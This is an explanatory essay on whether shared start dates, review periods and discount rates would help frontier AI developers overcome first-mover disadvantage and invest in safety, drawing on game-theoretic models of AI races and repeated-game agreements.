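# Whether a shared time horizon would lead AI developers to invest in safety together

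## What a planning horizon is, and why moving first on safety can cost

A planning horizon is how far ahead an organisation looks when it decides what to spend. Companies tend to plan for a quarter, a year or five years, elected governments for a term of office, and Britain's Forestry Commission for a century. Horizons also differ among AI developers, their investors and the governments that regulate them. AI developers here means companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build the most capable ("frontier") AI systems.

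Differences in planning horizon matter for safety investment, which is the money, computing power, staff or delay that a developer accepts to make its AI systems less likely to cause harm. Much of this investment benefits the developer only later, if at all. A company that looks one year ahead may turn down a programme that would seem sensible over five. One possible remedy is a common horizon, in which every developer's safety commitments start and end on the same agreed dates and someone then judges them. The hope is that developers would invest early more readily if they all did so over the same period, and that none would then lose by going first. Few studies test this idea directly.

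### Planning, judging and discounting

People easily confuse the planning horizon with the evaluation horizon, which is the period after which somebody judges whether a choice succeeded. Benartzi and Thaler (1993), in *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, separate the two with the example of a young saver who is putting money aside for retirement in thirty years but feels every gain and loss when a letter from the mutual fund arrives each quarter. The saver's planning horizon is thirty years and the evaluation horizon is three months. In their model, investment choices depend mostly on the evaluation horizon. Somebody who saves for thirty years but checks the results annually chooses much the same investments as somebody who will spend the money in a year.

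The reason is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. A person who feels each dollar lost two and a half times as strongly as a dollar won would decline a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, because the possible win counts for 100 and the possible loss for −125. The same person would accept two such bets if the result were announced only after both were over. There would then be a quarter chance of winning $400 (worth 100), a half chance of winning $100 (worth 50) and a quarter chance of losing $200 (worth −125), for a total of +25. Each bet has the same odds as before, but the person sees only the combined result instead of evaluating each bet separately.

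Benartzi and Thaler calculated that the historical gap between stock and bond returns is consistent with investors who evaluate their holdings about once a year. They inferred this from prices, without observing how often investors checked, and AI developers differ from investors. But the distinction between how far ahead people plan and how often their results are judged still applies to developers. A developer's founders can sincerely plan for the next decade while their board or lenders judge them on this year's revenue.

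A discount rate is how much less a decision-maker counts a gain or loss for each month or year of delay. At 10 percent a year, 110 next year counts the same as 100 today. Discounting gradually reduces the weight of later outcomes, whereas an evaluation horizon excludes everything after a set date. If a board judges results at five years, a benefit that arrives in year six counts for nothing, however large. With no cut-off and a 10 percent annual discount rate, the board would still count that benefit at a little over half its value.

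An official's planning horizon often comes with the job. In *Breaking the tragedy of the horizon*, a speech given as governor of the Bank of England, Carney (2015) put the horizon for monetary policy at two years and the horizon for financial stability at about a decade. Carney argued that the worst effects of climate change lay beyond both, and beyond the business and political cycles, so the people in charge had no direct incentive to prevent them. A more patient official would not help much, because the mandate sets the horizon.

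### One safety programme, three verdicts

Suppose, ignoring discounting for now, that a safety programme costs a developer 10 a quarter for four quarters and returns 4 a quarter from the fifth quarter on. The cost may come from salaries or a late release, but in AI much of it is computing power. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that customer services, capability research and safety research all draw on the same chips. Chips used for one are therefore unavailable to the others. People in the field often call this burden an "alignment tax", which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as computation and time that slow development down. The returns might come from fewer expensive failures or greater customer trust.

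The running total is −40 after one year, with nothing yet earned back, and −24 after two years. It reaches zero after three and a half years and +24 after five. Boards that judge at one, two and five years therefore reach different verdicts, even though they agree on every figure.

Discounting makes the programme look worse because its costs come before its benefits. A board that judges results over five years and discounts at about 22 percent a year would put the programme's net value at roughly zero.

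The example also assumes that the programme earns back its cost, which is optimistic for some kinds of safety work. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) distinguishes frequent failures from rare catastrophes. A developer that stops its models from making things up would win customers, so competition rewards that work. Protection against a rare disaster gives no reliable advantage over rivals, and the research it requires has large upfront costs and benefits competitors who paid nothing for it. Trout adds that such work might still serve a firm's long-term interests, but that the short-term race for market share limits the firm's ability to act on them.

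Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, supports the claim that developers neglect safety with press accounts of them rushing tests for dangerous capabilities, and with a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. The survey measures what researchers want rather than what firms spend, but the argument about spillovers doesn't depend on the survey. If most of the benefit goes to other people, the developer's return of 4 shrinks, and if it shrinks enough, no planning horizon is long enough to make the investment worthwhile.

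### When rivals do not follow

First-mover disadvantage is the loss a developer or country suffers by accepting a safety cost before its rivals do. The economics consultancy Oxera illustrates it in *When to give the green light to green agreements* (2021) with two firms that could each switch to a greener technology. Customers will not pay enough extra to cover the technology's higher cost, so a firm that switches alone loses money, and the two have to switch together. Simultaneous action means that everyone adopts the same rule at the same time, so nobody bears its cost alone. The same worry about governments motivates the Simultaneous Policy campaign. Its founder, Bunzl, argues in *Simpol* (2023) that no country can act first without making its economy uncompetitive.

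AI developers describe their own position in much the same way. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, describes this as a "collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company therefore separates the measures it plans to take whatever others do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It also makes some commitments that depend on what its competitors are doing.

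Anthropic says that the situation it fears has not yet arisen. A company that would have to pay for safety also has some interest in telling the public that paying for it alone is ruinous, so statements like these are better evidence of what developers believe, or want others to believe, than of how large the loss is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk "may" face competitive disadvantages, such as losing market share while they delay a release for more testing.

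If such a loss adds 3 a quarter to the cost of the programme for as long as rivals do not match it, the developer loses 13 a quarter in the first year and gains only 1 a quarter afterwards.

| Quarters since the start | Running total if rivals match at once | Running total if rivals never match |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −40 | −52 |
| 8 | −24 | −48 |
| 14 | 0 | −42 |
| 20 | +24 | −36 |
| 56 | +168 | 0 |

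A board that judges at five years would have accepted the programme before, but it now faces a total of −36 and refuses. It would have to wait fourteen years to break even. If every rival instead matches the programme from the first day but the board judges at two years, the total is −24 and the board refuses again. In this example, neither a long horizon nor matching by rivals is enough on its own.

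The loss of 3 a quarter is an assumption, and for some kinds of safety, moving first brings a gain instead. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Each accident costs the agency that runs the chatbot. An agency that trains its chatbot more carefully lowers its own costs and takes business from the others, so competition generally pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profits. The supplier may spend too little, because its fees do not capture the whole benefit. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks and covers everyday errors, which resemble Trout's category of failures that customers notice. Moving first on safety can therefore cost a company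 money but doesn't always, and the case for a common horizon is strongest where customers reward safety least.

Rivals who match a safety programme may not go on matching it. Suppose two developers both judge their results at five years. If both run the programme, each ends 24 up. If one stays out, it avoids the cost and may also pick up some of the business that the other loses. If it picks up all of that business, 3 a quarter, it ends 60 up and is better off staying out whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies to the leading labs. If it picks up nothing, it ends at zero, so it would rather run the programme as long as the other does, and the only difficulty is getting both to start. Oxera treats the switch to green technology as a problem of this sort. In this example,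 an agreed date may be enough if staying out gains a developer less than 1.2 a quarter, but above that the developers also need something that makes leaving expensive.

Formal work on AI gives some support for treating a firm's patience and its rivals' conduct as separate factors. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can either race, developing AI as fast as possible, or pace, holding development to a speed that safety work can match. A lower discount rate, which means more patience, favours pacing. But over a middle range of risk, racing and pacing are both stable, meaning neither firm gains by changing course alone, so two equally patient firms could settle into either.

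### Four things a common horizon can mean

An agreement on "a common horizon" might fix a start date, an end date, a period of judgement or a discount rate. The example shows how much their effects differ.

A common start date removes the first-mover disadvantage because no developer has to wait for its rivals to follow. Without one, the early developer loses 3 for every quarter its rivals lag behind. A board that judges at five years has a surplus of 24, so it can accept a lag of less than eight quarters. A common start date does not help a board that judges at two years.

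If all the promises expire or come up for renewal on the same date, no developer remains bound after its rivals are free. But if developers started at different times, a shared review date means comparing programmes of different ages. Even ignoring the loss to rivals, a programme that began twenty quarters before the review would stand at +24, while an identical one that began twelve quarters before it would stand at −8, so a careless reviewer would call the older programme a success and the newer one a failure when they differ only in age.

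A common period of judgement gives every programme the same time to prove itself, say five years from its own start. This version would change the mind of the two-year board, provided that rivals match it. Such a period is hard to put into practice, even though it is easy to write into an agreement. Developers already have reporting calendars (Anthropic, for example, intends its risk reports to stay applicable for several months), but these don't oblige investors to wait. If lenders want results within a year, a board will probably put their deadline ahead of the agreed period.

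A common discount rate is the least visible of the four. Two boards that start on the same day and judge the programme at five years can still reach different decisions, because one that discounts at 10 percent a year accepts it and one that discounts at 30 percent refuses it. Developers could agree on a rate for a formal assessment, but it is harder to see how they could agree to be equally patient, since their patience depends partly on their finances. Trout notes that a startup that misses its growth targets may lose its backers, and a company in that position has little use for money that arrives in year five.

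A fully common horizon would give developers the same start, end and period of judgement, but would not change their discount rates. Whether it would work depends on whether longer horizons change how much developers spend on safety, and whether making the horizon common changes what their rivals do.

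## Models of AI races: what patience changes and what it leaves

AI developers might race because they are impatient or because they fear losing to one another. Longer horizons should slow them down if impatience is the cause. But if the cause is rivalry, developers that all look decades ahead could still race, and they would need some assurance about each other's conduct to slow down. Two economic models from the autumn of 2026 help separate these causes. Patience makes little difference to the speed of the race in one model, but in the other it can determine whether there is a race at all.

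### What a racing lab wants in return for a month of delay

Gan models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research for the whole period, and a lab that chooses a larger share finishes sooner. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and customers get the rest.

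Slower development is usually safer in this model because safety knowledge builds up over time, so a lab that takes longer knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability. The lab also spends longer exposed to the dangers of each level, but in Gan's main scenario the extra knowledge matters more.

Gan measures the danger as a hazard, the chance of a catastrophe per month given that none has happened yet, and adds up the hazard over the whole takeoff period. A total of 0.12 means about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. The safety value of a month, V, is how much one more month of delay lowers that total. If V is 1 percent a month, the extra month lowers it by 0.01.

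A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the future earnings of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, every lab ends up with a business worth B, and one lab also wins a commercial prize worth Π. Labs that finish earlier have better odds of winning it. Under these assumptions, a racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π

Here N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate. κ measures how strongly the prize depends on finishing early, with each month of head start multiplying a lab's odds of beating a given rival by e^κ. π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, Π/(Π + NB).

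The condition comes from comparing what a lab gains and loses by finishing a month later when all the labs are level. The lab produces only one Nth of the industry's hazard, so its delay lowers the total by V/N and raises the expected value of its stake by the same proportion. But everything it hopes to earn arrives a month later, which reduces the value of its stake by a proportion r, and its odds of winning get worse. A level lab has a 1/N chance of the prize, and in Gan's contest formula a month's delay lowers that chance by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). Multiplying this by the prize Π and dividing by the lab's expected payoff, Π/N + B, gives a proportional loss of κ(N−1)π/N. The lab therefore waits if V/N is at least r + κ(N−1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives Gan's condition.

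Gan's main scenario has three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month (3 percent a year), a κ of 7.5 percent a month and a π of one half. With these values, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The right-hand side of the condition, which Gan calls the hurdle, is about 8.3 percent a month. Discounting accounts for 0.25 of it. Another 0.50 arises because each lab weighs a full month of lost earnings against only a third of the safety benefit. The remaining 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize.

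A rule that sets the same research share for every lab removes nearly all of the hurdle. The labs finish together, so none loses ground by waiting, and the rule accounts for the whole hazard. Under the rule, labs accept a month of delay if V is at least r, which is 0.25 percent. A racing lab requires 33 times as much safety for the same delay.

### How far patience lowers the hurdle

Gan does not work out what more patient labs would do, but the answer follows from the formula. If labs had unlimited patience (r = 0) and nothing else changed, the hurdle would fall only from about 8.3 to 7.5 percent. In Gan's results, a hurdle of 8.3 percent corresponds to a research share of 50 percent and a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. With a weaker contest, the hurdle is about 6.8 percent, the research share is 25 percent, and the probability of catastrophe is 66 percent. Labs with unlimited patience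 would fall between these two cases, so they would still be racing.

Gan's results for a common rule look very different.

| Three labs | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Choosing separately, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
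| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The last row matters for any agreement with an end date. If the labs may delay by at most a year, they reduce risk by 28 percentage points, compared with 69 under the unlimited rule.

In this model, a longer time horizon does little to end the race, but it has a large effect on how cautious a pace the labs would agree on once they have a common rule. The rule's hurdle is the discount rate, so Gan's figures can show what labs with other discount rates would agree to. Labs that discounted at 9 percent a year instead of 3 would choose a takeoff period of 55 months and accept a 12 percent probability of catastrophe. At 33 percent a year, they would choose about 37 months and accept a 33 percent probability.

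Gan also calculates what happens when only one lab adopts the common rule's research share. Its two rivals slow down from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This is 27 percent of the reduction when the rule binds all three labs. The careful lab finishes about four years after its rivals, and by Gan's contest formula its chance of the prize drops from a third to about 1 percent. A voluntary promise by all three would not last, because at the agreed pace each would gain by speeding up again.

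An agreement to spend more on safety, with no limit on speed, would help less than one might expect. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the labs respond by putting 75 percent of their computing power into capability research, and customers get nothing. The probability of catastrophe still falls, to about 54 percent, but with a common rule on research it would be 4 percent at the same level of safety spending. (The White House accord that Gan analyses likewise covers safety controls and leaves speed alone.)

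### Where the contest figure comes from

The 7.5 percent for the contest is whatever the other two terms leave unexplained, not an estimate of how badly real labs want to win. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research. At that speed, V is about 8.3 percent. Gan then picks the value of κ that makes racing labs choose that speed.

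This makes the assumed discount rate very important. At 3 percent a year, discounting and the shared hazard account for 0.75 of the 8.3, and the contest accounts for the rest. If labs discounted at 10 percent a year, the contest would account for about 5.8. At 30 percent, it would account for about 0.75, and nearly all of the racing would come from impatience, made worse because each lab counts only a third of its hazard. Cutting the discount rate to zero would then be a powerful remedy, leaving a hurdle of only 0.75. Gan's result that rivalry matters much more than impatience therefore depends on assuming that labs are already patient. A rate of 3 percent a year seems low for companies that rely on impatient investors.

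The result also depends on how dangerous a full-speed race is. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe instead of 75. The hurdle that fits the assumed racing speed is then 1.7 percent a month, of which about 1.0 comes from the contest, so perfect patience would lower the hurdle by more than 40 percent. Below a probability of about 12 percent, no value of κ fits, because discounting and the shared hazard alone would make labs race faster than assumed. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the probability of catastrophe are 5 to 10 percent, although Gan reasonably argues that the figure for a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates.

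Gan also measures the contest's importance by removing it and seeing how much of the gap between racing and a common rule disappears. In the main scenario, removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap. If each lab already counts all the hazard it adds, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39 percent. The order matters because counting only a third of the hazard has the same effect as tripling every private reason to hurry, including the prize. Averaging the two orders gives 65 percent. With the lower probability of catastrophe, the three figures are 69, 20 and 44 percent. When Gan varies the other assumptions one at a time and removes the contest first, the share stays between 69 and 96 percent.

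The contest matters in all the reported cases, but its exact share depends mostly on the assumptions. Comparing one careful lab with a common rule seems more useful for judging first-mover disadvantage, though it uses the same fitted contest.

### When racing and pacing are both stable

In Gan's model, labs pick a speed once and never react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose any speed from zero (a pause) to one (racing) and change it at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed g.

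Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, profits grow at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1 if both firms race, and at g times that rate, or 0.5, if both pace. Racing together therefore adds 0.5 to the growth rate, which is worth the risk to both firms if the hazard is below 0.5.

A firm that slows down alone gives up more than it would if both firms slowed down. Its own speed falls by half, which lowers its profit growth by 1, while its rival's capability keeps rising as before. It slows down regardless of its rival only if the hazard is above 1. If the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, each firm prefers to slow down if its rival does and to race if its rival races. In general, the two cutoffs are (1−g)(α−β) and (1−g)α.

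The hazard may rise as firms get further above the threshold, so Fudenberg and Koh summarize it in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make a race starting from the threshold worth as much as it is under the changing hazard. With the values above, only racing is stable when the effective hazard is below 0.5, only pacing is stable when it is above 1, and both are stable in between.

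Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, in which the firms are level at the threshold and each currently earns profit at a rate of 1. Racing forever is worth 0.345 to each firm, and pacing forever is worth 0.4, or 16 percent more. But if a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gets 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced from the start. So neither firm wants to slow down first, even though both would be better off if they both did.

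An agreed start date could help most here. It would only have to convince each firm that the other will slow down too, without making either more patient or public-spirited. Fudenberg and Koh also show that the threat of a permanent race after any breach can keep both firms to the agreement. Below the lower cutoff, that threat is useless because the firms prefer the race to the agreement.

An agreement can also come too late. If the leading firm is already far above the threshold, it would have to pause for a long time while safety catches up, and the danger would continue during the pause. The leader may then prefer to keep racing, even if pacing would have been stable from a better starting point.

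### Patience depends on how the danger grows

In this model, greater patience can favour pacing but never racing. It favours pacing only by raising the effective hazard, because neither cutoff depends on the discount rate. If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, the worst dangers of a race come late, and a patient firm gives them more weight. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, the effective hazard equals that constant and patience changes nothing.

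The effect can be large. Fudenberg and Koh do not vary the discount rate in their example, but putting other rates into their formula gives the results below. One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability, so a rate of 3 does not mean 300 percent a year, and only the comparison between rows matters.

| Discount rate | Effective hazard if danger rises with distance | Stable outcomes | Effective hazard if danger is constant | Stable outcomes |
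|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | Racing only | 0.90 | Racing or pacing |
| 3 | 0.90 | Racing or pacing | 0.90 | Racing or pacing |
| 2 | 1.12 | Pacing only | 0.90 | Racing or pacing |

When the danger rises with distance, a change in patience moves the same two firms from a race that no agreement could stop to a pace that needs no agreement. The firms stay between these two cases if the danger is constant, however patient they become, and only coordination can help.

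It is hard to say which column is closer to the truth. Gan's main scenario resembles the rising case, with three quarters of the hazard of a full-speed race in the second half of the capability range, but that too is an assumption. The answer matters a good deal for whether developers should work on lengthening horizons or on matching each other's behaviour.

Patience matters even less in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two firms that can each permanently stop development. The danger comes only from developing further, so a firm that stops keeps earning from the technology it already has. A firm deciding whether to continue compares the percentage by which its profits would grow with the chance of losing them all. A more patient firm values its future profits more highly, but this increases the possible gain and the possible loss in the same proportion, because both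 apply to the same profits. The discount rate therefore cancels out.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the leading firm stops between two limits, neither of which depends on patience. The lower limit is where a firm with no competition would stop, and the upper limit rises as profits depend more on being ahead. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that excessive risk-taking "arises even with risk-neutral, patient agents".

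Firms in these models cannot choose how much to spend on safety research. In Gan's game the safety share is fixed, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* the threshold rises by itself, so both are about delay as a form of safety investment. The speed at which the threshold rises does matter, though. If g were 0.75 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and a constant hazard of 0.9 would leave pacing as the only stable outcome. Faster safety research, if someone funds it, could therefore succeed where patience has no effect.

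### How long a rival can hide its progress

The agreements discussed so far rely on firms seeing what their rivals do. But AI developers often use their newest models internally for some time before releasing them. In an extension of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's progress becomes visible, earns profits and creates danger only after a fixed delay. A firm can then race in secret while its rival keeps pacing. By the time the rival finds out and starts racing, the first firm has a lead that the rival can never close.

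Pacing fails below the lower cutoff, even with a very short delay, and holds at or above the upper cutoff, however long the delay. Between the cutoffs, as long as the hazard never gets too high, pacing holds up to a maximum delay, at which secret racing becomes worth as much as honest pacing.

With a constant hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, their formula gives a limit of about 0.61 units of time. By then, a secret racer would have a lead of 0.3 units of capability, which would raise its profit by over 80 percent. The limit rises with patience, from 0.17 at a discount rate of 10 to 0.98 at a discount rate of 2, even though the regions do not change. A patient firm cares more about the long race that follows discovery, so it takes a longer period of secrecy to tempt it to race.

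Patience and openness can therefore partly replace each other. Developers with long horizons could tolerate slower reporting, while impatient ones would need to see each other's internal progress almost immediately. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the companies, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the reporting delay.

Slow detection is also dangerous in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, where news of a firm's decision to stop reaches its rival after a random delay. If the news is slow enough, neither firm may ever stop, and disaster is then certain. But faster news does not always help, because when firms are moderately confident that their rivals are rational, somewhat quicker detection can tempt each to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Stopping early becomes stable again only when detection is faster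 still. On this account, a reporting system that is only slightly better than none could make an agreement harder to start.

### Why firms might ask for common rules

A company may want a rule that it would never follow alone, for reasons that need not involve patience. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks. Investing in speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, while investing in safety lowers the chance of disaster but delays AGI. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms increases the share spent on speed.

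When the number of firms passes a critical level, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the researchers work, a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so dropping out gives it little protection and it might as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reports a similar result from a model of investment timing, in which firms in a "suicide region" deploy as fast as they can despite expecting to lose money. More patience does not obviously help a firm in this position, because it cannot escape the danger by leaving the race.

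Bueno de Mesquita suggests that some AI companies may call for regulation, even as they invest heavily in going faster, because it would relieve the pressure to keep up with rivals. This is plausible, but a company could also support rules because they would burden its smaller competitors more, and the model cannot show which motive a given company has.

The models disagree about how much one firm could achieve by slowing down first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can credibly commit to being more careful, its competitors should slow down too, which could benefit everyone. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down themselves if the prize is large compared with the rest of the business, and by speeding up if it is small. Gan's main scenario happens to lie exactly on the boundary, where a small slowdown has no effect on rivals.

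Both models give reasons to worry about having more competitors. In Gan's model, the hurdle rises from 5.0 percent a month with two labs to 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four, while the probability of catastrophe rises from 53 to 75 to 81 percent. An agreement that leaves out one developer could therefore lose much of its value, because its members would still have a rival to fear.

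Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can lead firms to release AI too early, to gain a first-mover advantage, or too late, because they hope to learn from their rivals' experiments. The risk of a race grows as the firms' technologies become more alike. Where firms are waiting for each other, a common start date would bring releases forward.

### When patience makes a lead more valuable

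The models in Gan and in Fudenberg and Koh give all firms the same discount rate, so they can be used to compare a patient industry with an impatient one, but not a patient developer with an impatient rival. Studying unequal discount rates or end dates requires a different kind of model. Both models also assume that firms discount the future gradually, so a board that ignores everything after year five could behave quite differently.

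Gan's model also assumes that the prize and the ordinary business have fixed values, whatever the discount rate. In reality, much of the value of winning would probably come from years of market leadership, which a patient company would value more. If the prize and the ordinary business paid out over the same period, patience would raise both equally and π would stay at one half. But if the benefits of leadership came later, π would go up.

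A small increase in π would cancel the benefit of patience. Cutting the discount rate to zero lowers Gan's hurdle by 0.75, and raising π from 0.50 to 0.55 returns it to its original level. With π at 0.75 and the original discount rate, the labs in Gan's model race as fast as the model allows, and the probability of catastrophe is 81 percent.

Research on conflict has found the same effect outside AI. *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) describes two sides that compete for 100 in every round. Each spends 30 a round on arms or lawyers to protect its position. If they settle, they split the 100 and each keeps 20 a round after this spending. If they fight, the fight destroys 30, the loser drops out for good, and the winner gets the full 100 in every later round without having to arm.

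With only one round, settling is worth 20 to each side and fighting is worth 5 on average, so they settle. If there is a 75 percent chance of another round after each one, they can expect four rounds on average. Settling is then worth 80 and fighting 155, so they fight. They switch to fighting when the chance of another round passes one third. That threshold is the 30 that a fight destroys, divided by the sum of that 30 and the 60 that the two sides together spend on arms each round. Most of the 72 participants in a laboratory test chose to fight more often when the game was more likely to continue. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, had already shown in a related model that waste from conflict can grow as the two sides value the future more.

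These results seem to contradict *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where patience never favours racing even though a firm can gain a permanent lead. The main difference is what the loser can do afterwards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that falls behind can still race, which exposes the leader to disaster, and a patient leader takes that threat seriously. In McBride and Skaperdas's model, the loser can do nothing. A longer horizon should therefore help if AI developers expect their rivals to remain in business and able to respond. If they believe that no rival will be able to challenge the winner, a longer horizon gives them more reason to race.

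McBride and Skaperdas also assume that the two sides cannot make binding long-term agreements about arms. They can agree on a split for now, but each has to keep paying to defend its position. A developer that signs a one-year safety commitment and expects an open contest afterwards is in much the same situation. If developers could bind one another for longer, they would save more of what they now spend on keeping up with each other. McBride and Skaperdas expect that people who value the future highly would also be more willing to pay for the institutions that enforce such agreements.

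## Theory of agreements: shared dates, review periods and conditional promises

A common horizon needs an end date, and a known end date can lead developers to stop cooperating long before it arrives. Suppose two developers decide each year whether to be careful about safety or to cut corners. Each earns 3 if both are careful and 1 if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it earns 5 and the careful one earns nothing. In any single year, a developer earns more by cutting corners, whatever its rival does.

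Now suppose both developers know that the game lasts exactly five years. In year five there is no later cooperation to preserve, so both cut corners. Both can foresee this in year four, so being careful then would gain them nothing later, and they cut corners that year too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. Each developer ends up with a total of 5 over the five years instead of 15. The argument holds equally for fifty years, although people in laboratory experiments often cooperate for longer than it predicts.

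The result changes if another year may always follow, because each developer can then threaten to cut corners for good once the other has done so. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight that a developer gives to next year's earnings compared with this year's. Staying careful is at least as good as cheating if

3/(1−δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1−δ)

The left side is 3 a year forever. The right side is 5 now and 1 in every later year. The condition holds if δ is at least one half.

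This δ combines patience with the chance that the game continues. As Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023) explain in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, a player who believes each round has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another behaves like one who is sure of the next round but values its payoff at 90 percent of a payoff now. A developer that discounts at 10 percent a year therefore needs at least a 55 percent chance each year that the agreement will continue, and one that discounts at 30 percent needs at least 65 percent.

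Parties to an agreement still have a reason to comply in its final year if they expect to renew it and will renew only with those who kept their word. An end date weakens cooperation most when nothing that happens afterwards depends on how the parties behaved before it.

A limit on how far ahead boards look is also less harmful to cooperation than a fixed date, provided the limit moves forward each year. A board that always looks three years ahead compares 9 from staying careful with 7 from cheating (5 + 1 + 1), and it will make the same comparison next year, so cooperation can continue. But if every board counts only the results up to the end of 2030, they all share a final year and cooperation begins to unravel.

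All this applies only if a developer gains by cheating on a careful rival. If cheating earned 2 instead of 5, two careful developers would stay careful even in the last year. The same is true in the middle range of risk in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where racing and pacing are both stable, so a known end date does no harm there.

Impatience may also weaken an agreement without destroying it. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) analyses a repeated game in which countries cut their greenhouse gas emissions. Countries with a discount factor of at least one half keep to the cuts they would ideally agree on. With a discount factor of 0.3, they would cheat on those cuts but keep to cuts 60 percent as deep.

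### Developers who value time differently

Developers can reach an agreement even if some are more patient than others. *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences* (Lehrer and Pauzner, 1999) shows that players with different discount factors can both gain by trading payoffs over time.

The game that Agranov and colleagues use illustrates this. In each round, two players who coordinate can share 7 points, with 6 for one and 1 for the other. The impatient player has a discount factor of 0.3 and the patient player 0.9. If they take turns getting the 6, starting with the impatient player, the impatient player's points are worth 6.9 in total and the patient player's 33.7. If the impatient player instead gets the 6 in the first two rounds and the patient player gets it in every later round, the totals rise to 7.9 and 50.5, even though each round still yields 7 points.

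AI developers could also trade obligations over time. A developer whose lenders want quick results might start with light obligations and accept heavy ones later, while a better-funded rival does the reverse. They would share a start date and a review date but follow different schedules in between. Fujishige and Chen (2013) find that a longer horizon generally widens the range of possible trades, so a short agreement would leave less room for such a bargain.

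The impatient developer may enjoy its easy years and then leave. Lehrer and Pauzner find that players usually cannot sustain every trade that would benefit both, however patient they are. A plan can benefit a player overall but still become worse than leaving from some later date on. A developer that accepts the heavy obligations first would be wise to ask for security, such as a deposit that its rival forfeits by leaving.

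### How long an agreement should last

The length of an agreement also affects what its members invest. Harstad studies countries that can bind themselves to emissions limits but decide separately how much to spend on green technology. AI developers would be in a similar position if they agreed on release dates or limits on computing power but each set its own budget for safety research.

A country that has built many wind farms can live with a low emission limit, so at each new round of talks the others will press it to accept one. Countries that foresee this build fewer of them beforehand. Economists call this a hold-up problem, because countries that have invested little can hold up the talks until they get better terms.

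Suppose a unit of technology costs 100 and keeps 90 percent of its capacity until the next period, and the discount factor is 0.9. In the middle of a long agreement, a country that buys a unit now saves 81 on next period's purchases, so the real cost is 19. In the last period before new talks, the country can expect the next set of limits to spread that saving across all the members. With five countries, it keeps only about 16 of the 81, so the real cost is about 84.

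Investment therefore drops as an agreement nears its end. Countries that negotiate every period, after investing, may invest even less than they would with no agreement, because they expect the talks to solve part of the problem. Harstad shows that this can leave all of them worse off than if they had never negotiated. This outcome is more likely when there are many countries and the technology is expensive and long-lasting.

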